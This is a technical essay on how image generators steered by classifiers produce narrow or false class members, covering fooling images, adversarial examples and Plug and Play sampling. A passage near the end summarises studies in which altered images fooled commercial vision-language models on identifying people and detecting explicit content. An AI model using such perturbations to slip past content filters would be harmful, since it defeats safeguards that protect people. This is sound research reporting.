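# Image generators that exploit a classifier: why images that are easy to classify can misrepresent their class

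## What a classifier's confidence says about an image, and what it leaves out

A conditional image generator produces new images of a class the user names, such as huskies or fire engines. An image classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The probability it gives to a class is its confidence in that class. Because a classifier can score any image, engineers have often used one to train or steer a generator, changing the output to raise the confidence for the requested class. They have done this by adjusting pixels directly, and also with generative adversarial networks (GANs, which train a generator against a second network that separates its images from real ones) and diffusion models (which build an image by removing noise in small steps).

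A generator pushed to make images that a classifier labels confidently can produce a narrow range of fairly obvious examples of its class. It can also produce images that do not belong to the class. These failures have different causes, and distinguishing them requires a little probability theory.

### Three probabilities and the rule that connects them

Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs, 500 of huskies and 500 of wolves. The animal is unmistakable in 300 photographs of each. The other 200 of each show a grey shape in falling snow, and in these the huskies look exactly like the wolves. For simplicity, we treat all pictures of one sort as the same image, so the collection contains only a clear husky, a clear wolf and a grey shape.

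The image prior, p(x), is a model of which images are realistic, whatever their class. In this example, it assigns a probability of 0.3 to the clear husky, 0.4 to the grey shape and 0.3 to the clear wolf. Classifier confidence, p(y|x), is the probability of a class given an image. For "husky", it should be 1 on the clear husky, 0.5 on the grey shape and 0 on the clear wolf. Even the output of a perfect classifier, meaning one that gives the true probabilities, can't determine whether a grey shape is a husky or a wolf. The generator should match the target conditional distribution, p(x|y), which is the probability of each image given a class. Among real huskies, 60% are clear and 40% are grey shapes, so an accurate husky generator produces grey shapes 40% of the time.

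Bayes' rule connects the three:

p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of the class in the whole collection, 0.5 for huskies. For the grey shape the rule gives 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.4, which agrees with the count. Once the user has fixed the class, p(y) is the same for every image, so the images' relative probabilities depend only on the product p(x) p(y|x). *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) describes an image generator built on this product. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) gives the version that diffusion models use, which replaces the probabilities with gradients of their logarithms. The direction that makes an image more probable for its class is then the sum of the direction that makes it more realistic and the direction that raises the true probability of the class.

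A generator that combines p(x) and p(y|x), each with weight one and both correct, therefore yields exactly the target conditional distribution. There is nothing wrong with using a classifier as such. The trouble comes from dropping the prior, over-weighting the classifier, or using a wrong classifier, and the husky collection is small enough to show each case:

- With no prior, a search for the highest confidence returns clear huskies only. Grey shapes vanish.
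- With weight two on the classifier, its factor enters the product squared. The clear husky keeps 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and the grey shape drops to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so grey shapes fall from 40% of the output to 25%, although the classifier is still perfect.
- With both weights at one but a classifier that wrongly gives the grey shape 0.8 for "husky", grey shapes rise to 52%. Classifier errors can push a generator towards the hard images as well as away from them.

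The weight is an ordinary setting in practice. In *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) write it as a factor γ that multiplies the classifier's gradient.

### What a generator gains by leaving out the hard cases

Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits if the logarithms are to base two. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about the class that remains after seeing the image. The clear photographs leave no uncertainty, and each grey shape leaves one bit. Grey shapes make up 40% of the collection, so H(Y|X) is 0.4 bits.

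Cross-entropy compares two distributions. In the definition that Sahu and colleagues use, H(P,Q) is the average of −log Q when outcomes occur with the frequencies in P. For the grey shape, P gives husky and wolf a probability of 0.5 each. A classifier that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a cross-entropy of 1.32 bits, and a perfect classifier, which matches P, has 1 bit. The difference of 0.32 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. In general, H(P,Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

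Training a classifier usually means lowering its average cross-entropy over real, labelled images. Those images are fixed, so their ambiguity is constant and only the KL divergence can shrink. Lower cross-entropy therefore means a better classifier. But a generator trained to minimise the same quantity can change the images. With a perfect classifier and faithful output, the average is 0.4 bits. Even with that perfect classifier, the generator can lower the average to zero by never producing a grey shape.

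KL divergence can also measure how badly a generator misrepresents its class, but the result depends on the direction of the comparison. If a generator makes only clear huskies and omits the other 40% of the class, the divergence of its output from the real huskies is 0.74 bits. The divergence in the opposite direction is infinite, because the generator gives the omitted images probability zero. A training objective based on the finite direction therefore penalises missing images far less.

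### Confidence and density in a case with exact numbers

The collection has only three images, which hides something important about images that lie far from every other class. So replace each image with a single number x. Two classes, + and −, are equally common. Numbers in class + follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, and numbers in class − follow one with mean −1 and variance 1. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, use this same pair as a test case. Dividing one bell curve by the other shows that class + is exp(2x) times as dense as class − at the point x, and hence

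p(+|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

This is the perfect classifier for the problem. The decision boundary, where the two classes are equally probable, lies at x = 0.

| x | Confidence in class + | Density of class +, relative to its value at the mean |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.135 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.607 |
| 1 (class mean) | 0.881 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.135 |
| 10 | almost 1 | exp(−40.5), about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

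The confidence and density columns rise together up to x = 1, which is probably why confidence is so easily mistaken for a measure of quality. Beyond x = 1, the mean of class +, confidence keeps rising as x moves away from the other class, while density falls as x moves away from its own. The points −1 and 3 are equally common in class +, but confidence is 0.119 at −1 and 0.998 at 3. Members of the class are about four and a half times as dense at the decision boundary, where the classifier gives both classes equal probability, as they are at x = 3.

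About 16% of class + lies below zero, where a perfect classifier favours the wrong class. The classifier's average confidence in class + is about 0.78 over all real members of the class. A generator whose output averaged 0.95 would score higher than the real class, and that score alone would be enough to show that it was sampling from a different distribution. Wu and colleagues proved that, for mixtures of normal distributions and under mild conditions, putting extra weight on the classifier raises confidence and reduces the spread of the output.

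The near-certainty at x = 10 is correct, because a member of either class found there would almost surely be a +. But confidence only compares the listed classes with each other, so it doesn't show whether the point is a plausible member of any of them.

Neural classifiers have the same gap because of how they compute probabilities. A network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) point out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.881, and so do logits of 102 and 100. Standard training doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores, but that level could hold an estimate of p(x), and Grathwohl and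 colleagues trained networks in which it does.

Even density is an imperfect measure of how typical x is when x has many dimensions, as an image does. Grathwohl and colleagues note that a point can have high density and still be nearly impossible to sample if the region around it is small enough. For example, a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions is densest at its centre, but samples from it land about 100 units away. A generator that simply maximized p(x|y) would therefore also misrepresent its class. It has to sample from the distribution, so that common and less common images appear in the right proportions.

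### A narrow selection and a false member

The bias towards easy examples is the over-production of images far from the decision boundary. It arises even with a perfect classifier, which is the case shown in the table, so a more accurate classifier would not remove it. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about one well-known family of GANs. Even with the best possible classifier, training would push a generator that had already learned the real distribution away from that distribution.

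A generator can also exploit classifier error by producing an image that the classifier scores confidently although the image does not belong to the class. The extreme case is the fooling image, which people cannot recognise as anything in particular. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such images for networks that recognised digits and everyday objects, with confidence as high as 99.99%. Their leading hypothesis was that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, so the region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a high score without resembling the class. They suggested that a model of p(x) would expose such images, but they could not test the idea because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to such varied photographs.

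The hypothesis has some theoretical support. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for networks built from ReLU units, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the confidence in some class towards 1. ReLU units are a very common type that passes positive inputs on and sets negative ones to zero. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. The paper also proves that another design, the radial basis function network, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its training data. This behaviour is probably safer for steering a generator, but it would give the wrong answer at x = 10 in the two-class example.

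Labeling a patch of static "lion" is an error because people can see it is not a lion, not because the classifier's confidence differs from a true p(y|x). Where no real image of any class ever occurs, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, so p(y|x) is undefined.

One fooling image is enough to reveal an exploited error, but detecting the bias towards easy examples requires comparing a large set of outputs with the real class, since each clear image of a husky is accurate on its own. The two failures can also occur together. The bias plausibly leads to exploited errors, because the further a generator moves from the decision boundary, the fewer real images the classifier had there to learn from.

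Good test results give little protection against a generator exploiting a classifier's errors. A calibrated classifier, as Grathwohl and colleagues define it, is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. But the tests measure that rate on real images, and it may not hold for images from a generator trained to raise the classifier's confidence. A small average error also does not guarantee that the classifier will steer a generator in a good direction. Sahu and colleagues constructed classifiers whose probabilities come ever closer to the truth while the errors in their gradients, which steer a diffusion model, grow without limit.

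### Frozen classifiers and classifiers trained alongside the generator

An auxiliary classifier is one whose score is part of the generator's objective. Some auxiliary classifiers are frozen, meaning that they are trained beforehand and their weights stay fixed while the generator runs or learns. In the Plug and Play design of Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, a user can replace a classifier trained on objects with one trained on places and get pictures of ballrooms and jail cells, even though the generator was never trained on such images. Using a frozen classifier is risky because its weak spots also stay fixed throughout the search.

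The alternative is to train the classifier alongside the generator. *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016) introduced the best-known version, in which the network that separates real from generated images also outputs class probabilities. A weak spot in the classifier can then move or disappear as training proceeds, but the class output still does not measure realism. In the original method, it learns from both real and generated images, and according to *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier*, it cannot tell them apart. Updating the classifier also does not remove the bias towards easy examples, because a grey shape in the snow is ambiguous to any classifier with correct probabilities.

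## Maximising a classifier's score without a model of real images

The most direct way to get a picture out of a classifier is to search for the image it scores highest, with little or no image prior. This method, activation maximisation, began as a tool for studying networks. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, used it to find out what individual units inside a trained network respond to. They kept the network's weights fixed and ran the same procedure for each unit:

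1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, which gives the change in activation for a slight change in each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Rescale the image to the average norm (overall magnitude) of the training images, then return to step 2 until the activation stops rising.

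Without step 4, the search could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. The procedure looks for the image x that maximises the activation h(x) while its norm ‖x‖ stays fixed at ρ.

Erhan and colleagues ran the maximisation from nine random starts on networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them, because a function this complicated could have many separate peaks. This consistency is useful for studying a unit, but an image generator needs to produce varied images of a class. One of their networks was also a generative model, so they could switch a unit on and sample matching images. The samples could look like training examples, while maximisation gave something closer to parts of images. The two methods correspond to sampling from p(x|y) and maximising p(y|x), with a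 hidden unit in place of the class.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to whole classes. Their classifier had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They started from a blank image and maximised

S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S is the logit for the chosen class and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large pixel values. They used the logit because a search can also raise the confidence by lowering the logits of other classes. When they did try maximising confidence, the pictures were less clear.

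The penalty −λ‖x‖² is a very weak image prior. Up to a constant, it is the logarithm of a normal density in which every pixel varies independently, so a typical sample is static. A photograph of a husky and an image of static get the same penalty if they have the same norm.

### Searches that end in unrecognisable images

Nguyen and colleagues hoped their searches would produce recognisable pictures. They mostly used evolutionary algorithms, which need no gradient. The algorithm stored the best image found so far for each class, mutated one of them at random, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the classifier gave the mutant a higher confidence score. One version mutated each pixel independently, while the other used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. This second encoding was capable of producing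 recognisable pictures, since visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used it to breed some, and the classifier's top label often matched those pictures too.

One target classifier was LeNet, which misclassified 0.94% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The other was AlexNet, whose top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet photographs.

| Classifier | How images mutated | Generations | Median confidence |
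|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | Patterned | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Patterned | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real validation photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly, so the patterned images scored about as well as the photographs it got right. Images made of independent pixels scored much lower on ImageNet, but still reached 99% confidence for 45 classes. Gradient ascent on the confidence also reached 99.99%, with mostly unrecognisable images.

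Many of the patterned images contained some feature of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A search that maximises confidence only has to find features that separate the class from the other 999, and completing the object doesn't raise the score. Scores were lowest for dogs and cats, which have many closely related classes in ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it is hard for an image to score high for one breed without also scoring for similar breeds. They also suggested that the classifier was harder to fool on dogs and cats because it had been trained on so many images of them. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

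*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* also reports retraining the classifiers with the fooling images as an extra class. This did not prevent fooling on MNIST. Even after repeated retraining, with new fooling images added each time, the last network classified images evolved against it with a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, adding 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

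The ImageNet result is probably less reassuring than it looks. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images into the fooling class, so it had learned to detect the style of the encoding. A search with another encoding might still have fooled it. Combining three different networks didn't prevent fooling either, since evolution still found images that scored an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

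### Why confidence stays high away from the data

Training corrects a classifier only where there are training examples. For other inputs, the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that common networks extrapolate in a nearly linear way.

Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. If every pixel value changes by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the logit rises by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.004, which is about one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, the logit rises by 6. If the other logits don't change, this raises the confidence from 1% to about 80%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with equal weights they would typically move the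 logit by about 0.016. A directed search can therefore raise the logit by an amount that random noise of the same strength almost never reaches, and its advantage grows with the number of pixels.

The same linearity makes the classifier more confident on inputs further from its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of pure noise to a neural network trained on MNIST. It mistakenly gave some digit more than 50% confidence on 98.35% of them, and its confidence in these mistakes averaged 92.8%. The researchers concluded that evolutionary search wasn't needed to produce fooling images, at least outside ImageNet, and that the geometric structure in those images came from how the search encoded them.

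The noise test was easy, though. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, but the noise had unit variance, so about two thirds of its values lay outside that range. The weak ImageNet result for independent pixels suggests that noise within the valid range is a harder starting point. The encoding made the patterns regular, but it can't fully explain the stitching and the buttons, because the classifier's scores determined which patterns survived.

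Repairs tend to work only on the kinds of images they were applied to. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to make no errors on their noise, but one gradient step away from the noise fooled it again. When Hein and colleagues trained networks to give equal confidence to all classes on noise images, high-confidence images remained close by. They then trained against the highest-confidence image in a neighbourhood of each noise image, which lowered confidence considerably, including on photographs from unrelated datasets. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an output for an extra class that provably dominates far enough from the data. As with the theorem on ReLU networks, though, a result about very distant inputs may have little bearing on the images a search can reach.

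### Adversarial examples

Unlike a fooling image, an adversarial example looks like an ordinary photograph, and usually is one with a tiny change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified image x and looked for the smallest change r that made the classifier give x + r a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixels in the valid range. The changes were hard to see in the AlexNet examples, and AlexNet labelled the changed photographs "ostrich" whatever they showed.

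The direction of a change to an image affects a classifier's accuracy far more than its size does. On MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes of about 0.06, chosen for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network's wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes along a suitable direction. This suggests that adversarial examples occupy broad regions, rather than the low-probability "pockets" described by Szegedy and colleagues, which random sampling around an image rarely hits. Goodfellow and colleagues' account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so the same direction works on both.

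The two kinds of image need different defences in a generator. An image prior should expose a fooling image, but it has much less evidence against a photograph of a wolf with a faint pattern that the classifier scores as "husky". Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model that could also classify digits, and small directed changes to the images raised its error rate from 0.88% to 97.5%. That was one early model on simple images, but it shows that modelling the data doesn't by itself protect a classifier.

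### Predictive features that people do not notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that a classifier often responds to real evidence that people can't see, rather than simply being wrong. It defines a feature f(x) as useful if it correlates with the label. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, this means the average of y·f(x) is positive. The feature is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a classifier will also rely on useful features that are not robust.

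"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For every training image, the researchers picked a class at random, changed the image imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. A new classifier trained only on this set still got 63.3% of normal test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% with ordinary training. The imperceptible changes must therefore have carried information that holds for real photographs.

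Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that some of that information might come from faint traces of ordinary visible features in the changes. He estimated that this leakage could explain at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. But Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version that is harder to explain by leakage, in which each class always received the same wrong label, as if every dog became a cat. Visible features then point to the wrong answer, since anything doglike suggests "cat", yet the new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy.

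Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, argued that the claim does not hold for all adversarial examples. He constructed some that reflect quirks of one classifier and nothing in the data. They do not transfer to other networks, and a new classifier can't learn the task from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, so the remaining disagreement is about how common each kind is. The patterns that classifiers respond to are also not always invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites experiments in which people guessed the machine's label at rates well above chance for most of the adversarial images.

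Either kind can lead a generator to produce a false member of the class. A faint texture may predict "husky" very well in real photographs, because it appears there with a husky, but optimisation can add the texture without the dog. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about most cases, making the classifier more accurate on real photographs won't fix this, since the texture helps accuracy. Training would have to penalise the classifier for relying on such features, as adversarial training does.

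### Recent vision-language models

Classifiers from 2014 are obsolete, but their successors can still be fooled by images altered for that purpose. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. They used publicly available models to compute small changes to images, then showed the altered images to commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. Across six models, the attacks on identifying people and on detecting explicit content succeeded 22% to 100% of the time.

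An attack can also change a model's confidence without changing any part of its answer. The attack in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) lowered confidence when the answer was right and raised it when the answer was wrong. Across four models, this made the confidence measures worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This matters for anyone who uses such a score to select generated images.

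Both experiments concern changes that leave an image's visible content mostly unchanged, so they are closer to Szegedy and colleagues' work than to the evolved images. They give good reason to expect that a search could still exploit a modern model's score, but they don't show how often it would produce an unrecognisable image that the model classifies with 99% confidence.

### What hand-made priors can and cannot fix

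To get clearer pictures from activation maximisation, people added simple rules about what images look like and applied most of them at every step of the search.

| Rule | Operation | What it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | Shrink all pixels slightly towards the average image | Extreme pixel values |
| Blur | Mix each pixel with its neighbours | Fine, high-frequency patterns |
| Small-pixel removal | Set the weakest pixels to zero | Faint clutter |
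| Jitter | Shift the image by a few random pixels | Patterns that score only in one exact position |
| Total variation | Penalise differences between neighbouring pixels | Speckle, with less damage to edges than blur |

Nguyen and colleagues tried decay, blur and small-pixel removal. With decay alone, the images became more recognisable and the average confidence was still 98.6%. With stronger blurring relative to the step size, many classes never reached 99% confidence, though some of the pictures were clearer. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new rules and also got more recognisable results. Ilyas and colleagues point out that such rules make the pictures less useful for studying a classifier, because they hide features that the classifier really uses. Hiding those features is an advantage for image generation.

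These rules all concern pixel values or small neighbourhoods, so none of them limits how many ears a fox has or requires a head to join a body. The classifier doesn't reliably limit the number of ears either. When Nguyen and colleagues removed repeated elements from their evolved images, confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. This is plausible for a convolutional network, which applies the same feature detectors across the whole image and can add up evidence from several places. The search therefore tends to return the same composition, with the most distinctive part of the object repeated across the frame.

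Nguyen and colleagues got different pictures from different starting noise, and separate evolutionary runs found different patterns for the same class. But this variety doesn't follow the target conditional distribution, because how often a search ends at a particular peak depends on where it starts and how the score slopes around that peak, not on how common such images are among real members of the class. Stronger blurring doesn't fix this.

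## Plug and Play Generative Networks: sampling with a frozen classifier and a learned image prior

A network trained on photographs can supply a much stronger image prior than rules such as blurring, and two designs from 2016 used such a network. The first, DGN-AM, restricted the search to images that a trained generator could produce. The second, Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN), added a little random noise and an estimate of which images are realistic. It was meant to sample from the product p(x) p(y|x) rather than search for its maximum.

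### Searching inside a generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched for a good input to a generator instead of a good set of pixels. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained this generator to reconstruct photographs from a code, which is the list of 4,096 numbers that a variant of AlexNet computes at its first fully connected layer, fc6. The search for a class repeats these steps:

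1. The generator turns the current code into an image.
2. The classifier computes the logit of the chosen class for that image.
3. Backpropagation through both networks gives the gradient of the logit with respect to the code.
4. The code moves a little in that direction. The program then shrinks it slightly and clips each number to a range measured on real photographs.

The weights of both networks stay fixed. Codes from lower layers produced repeated fragments, much as the earlier searches had, while fc6 codes produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each number in a lower layer describes only a small patch, whereas each fc6 number depends on the whole image. With lower-layer codes, the search therefore has to determine patch by patch whether the picture contains one robin or four.

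The generator restricted the search less than one might expect. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of photographs that they had cut into quarters and reassembled in random order. When they used the same generator to search for images of the scrambled classes, they got cut-up objects. They welcomed this result because it meant that the images reflected what the classifier had learned. It is also a warning for image generation, because the generator can evidently draw things that were not in its training photographs. The researchers also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its target unit and how recognisable it was.

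DGN-AM's pictures of one class also looked very similar to one another. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues compared its pictures of cardoons (a thistle-like plant) with real photographs. The generated pictures tended to show a close-up of a single plant against a green background. They closely matched the nine training photographs that most strongly activate the "cardoon" unit, while nine photographs drawn at random were much more varied. This looks like the bias towards easy examples, but Erhan and colleagues' searches had shown that hill-climbing alone can produce near-identical pictures.

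The highest-scoring image is not always the one a person would call typical. For dog breeds, DGN-AM often drew patches of fur instead of a dog on four legs. Only 4% of the training photographs of Irish terriers showed the standard view, compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird that DGN-AM drew well. When the researchers moved the standard views of terriers into a separate class, DGN-AM drew standing terriers for that class.

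### An update rule with three multipliers

PPGN changes an image x step by step according to the rule

x_next = x + ε₁ ∇log p(x) + ε₂ ∇log p(y|x) + noise

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to x and the noise is normal with standard deviation ε₃. With equal weights, the two gradients add up to the gradient of log p(x|y), as Bayes' rule requires. The noise lets the process leave one picture and find another.

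This is Langevin sampling if the gradient of the log-probability has weight σ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Over many small steps, the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability, so a sampler for the husky class would spend 40% of its time on grey shapes. An exact version, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, also compares the probabilities of the new and previous images at each step and rejects some of the steps. PPGN accepts every step because its prior provides gradients but no probabilities.

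Earlier methods are special cases of the rule. Activation maximisation without a prior sets (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) to (0, 1, 0), which amounts to treating every image as equally realistic. Adding the decay penalty changes the setting to (λ, 1, 0). Neither setting includes noise, so the search only follows the gradient, and all the variety in the images has to come from the starting point.

The rule also helps to explain why Simonyan and colleagues got clearer pictures by maximising the logit than by maximising the confidence. The rule uses the gradient of the logarithm of the confidence. The gradient of the confidence is that gradient multiplied by the confidence, so a search that starts at a confidence of 0.001 begins with a gradient 1,000 times too small. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such numerical problems caused the poor results, and they used the logarithm in their own experiments.

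### Estimating the prior by removing noise

Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but the rule needs only the gradient of its logarithm. PPGN takes this from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to recover a clean image from a copy with added noise. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved a result about the best possible autoencoder r when the noise is normal with a small variance σ² and training minimises squared error:

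r(x) − x ≈ σ² ∇log p(x)

The autoencoder's correction therefore points towards regions where the data are denser. For example, suppose the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best guess at the clean value behind a noisy x is x/(1 + σ²), so the correction divided by σ² is −x/(1 + σ²). The true gradient of log p(x) is −x. With σ = 0.1, the estimate is 1% too small, and with σ = 1 it is half the true value.

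The amount of training noise is hard to choose. Alain and Bengio found that with too much, the autoencoder learns a blurred version of the density. With too little, it is never trained on inputs far from the data, and a sampler that reaches such inputs may not return. The autoencoder's corrections may also not be the gradient of any function, in which case they don't correspond to any density p(x). Im, Belghanzi and Memisevic (2015), in *Conservativeness of untied auto-encoders*, find that denoising training enforces the necessary conditions for a gradient only locally.

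### Four versions of the prior

Nguyen and colleagues tried four learned priors. PPGN-x models pixels with a denoising autoencoder. PPGN-h keeps DGN-AM's generator and searches over fc6 codes, written h. A separate seven-layer denoising autoencoder models which codes are realistic.

Joint PPGN-h builds its autoencoder from networks it already contains. The generator turns a code into an image, and AlexNet's lower layers turn the image back into a code. The researchers trained the generator with noise added to the image, the code and an intermediate layer called pool5. Noiseless Joint PPGN-h has the same structure, but they trained it without noise. They also ran DGN-AM under the same framework for comparison.

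| Version | Source of the prior term | (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) | How the chain moved | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Autoencoder for pixels | (1, 10⁵, 25.6) | Slight changes over hundreds of steps | Increasingly blurry |
| DGN-AM | None | (0, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Same image after many steps | Better, but one composition |
| PPGN-h | Separate autoencoder for codes | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵) | Faster than PPGN-x, no faster than DGN-AM | Similar to DGN-AM |
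| Joint PPGN-h | Generator and AlexNet, trained with noise | (10⁻⁵, 1), with the training noise at three layers | Fastest | Better than all the above |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Generator and AlexNet, trained without noise | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | Slightly slower than Joint PPGN-h | Best |

The researchers judged movement and quality by eye, and the published comparison shows chains for only two classes, "planetarium" and "kite" (the bird). The largest improvement came with the loop through an image. Nguyen and colleagues think that the separate autoencoder in PPGN-h modelled the codes poorly, and that the task is easier when the model has to generate a realistic image as an intermediate step.

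They also varied the multipliers of the Noiseless version. With ε₁ = 0, the chain stayed on one image. With a small ε₁, it moved from one planetarium to another. With a large ε₁, the prior outweighed the class and the chain drifted through generic images. Adding more sampling noise often made the images worse and did not reliably make the chain move faster.

Working with codes loses some local detail. When the researchers used PPGN to fill a 100-by-100-pixel hole cut in a photograph, the filling tended to suit the scene, but it often didn't match the surrounding pixels until they added a term to the update rule that penalised the mismatch.

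### What almost no noise does to a sampler

The preferred setting, (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷), is very far from that of a Langevin sampler. A standard result shows how far, though Nguyen and colleagues do not apply it to their settings.

Let U be the logarithm of the target density, a the weight on its gradient and v the variance of the noise. In one dimension, each step adds aU′(x) plus the noise. After many small steps, the density of the chain's positions, q(x), stops changing. Two flows of probability must then cancel at every point. The gradient carries probability uphill at a rate of aU′q, and the noise spreads it from dense regions to sparse ones at a rate of (v/2)q′. Setting these equal gives q′/q = 2aU′/v, and therefore

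q(x) ∝ exp(2aU(x)/v)

If v = 2a, the exponent is U and the chain samples from the target. If v is smaller, the chain samples from the target raised to the power 2a/v. *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) starts from the same result in optimisation terms, with 2a/v as the inverse temperature. When 2a/v is large, the density concentrates around the points where U is highest, so a sample nearly maximises U.

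When the prior and the classifier have separate multipliers, each is raised to its own power in the density being sampled. The classifier's power is 2ε₂/ε₃², with ε₃ squared because it is a standard deviation. This is about 305 for PPGN-x, 2 × 10¹⁰ for PPGN-h and 2 × 10³⁴ for the Noiseless version. The formula does not cover Joint PPGN-h, which adds noise at three layers. At the PPGN-h setting, an image classified with 99.9% confidence would be about e^(180 million) times as probable as an equally realistic one classified with 99% confidence. A sampler that followed this density would practically never produce an image that is hard to classify, such as a grey shape in the snow.

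The noise in the Noiseless version is too small to change a typical fc6 value. The average value is about 10, and 64-bit numbers near 10 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart, so adding 10⁻¹⁷ leaves it unchanged. The noise could only affect values extremely close to zero.

Yet the chain did move from one planetarium to another. The autoencoder term probably drove it, because the chain stood still without that term. If the autoencoder's corrections are not the gradient of any function, they can keep moving the code without it settling on a peak. Steps large enough to overshoot would have a similar effect, and the formula for q assumes small steps. So the Noiseless version is close to an optimiser with an added term that keeps it moving. It can produce variety, but there's no reason to expect different kinds of planetarium to appear as often as they do among real ones.

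Nguyen and colleagues knew that separate multipliers change the temperature. They defended using them by saying that this worked better, and that stochastic gradients already contain noise, so a sampler needs to add less. That argument applies when a program estimates the gradient from random batches of data. In PPGN, both networks are frozen and one pass through them gives the gradient, so it's hard to see where noise in the gradient would come from.

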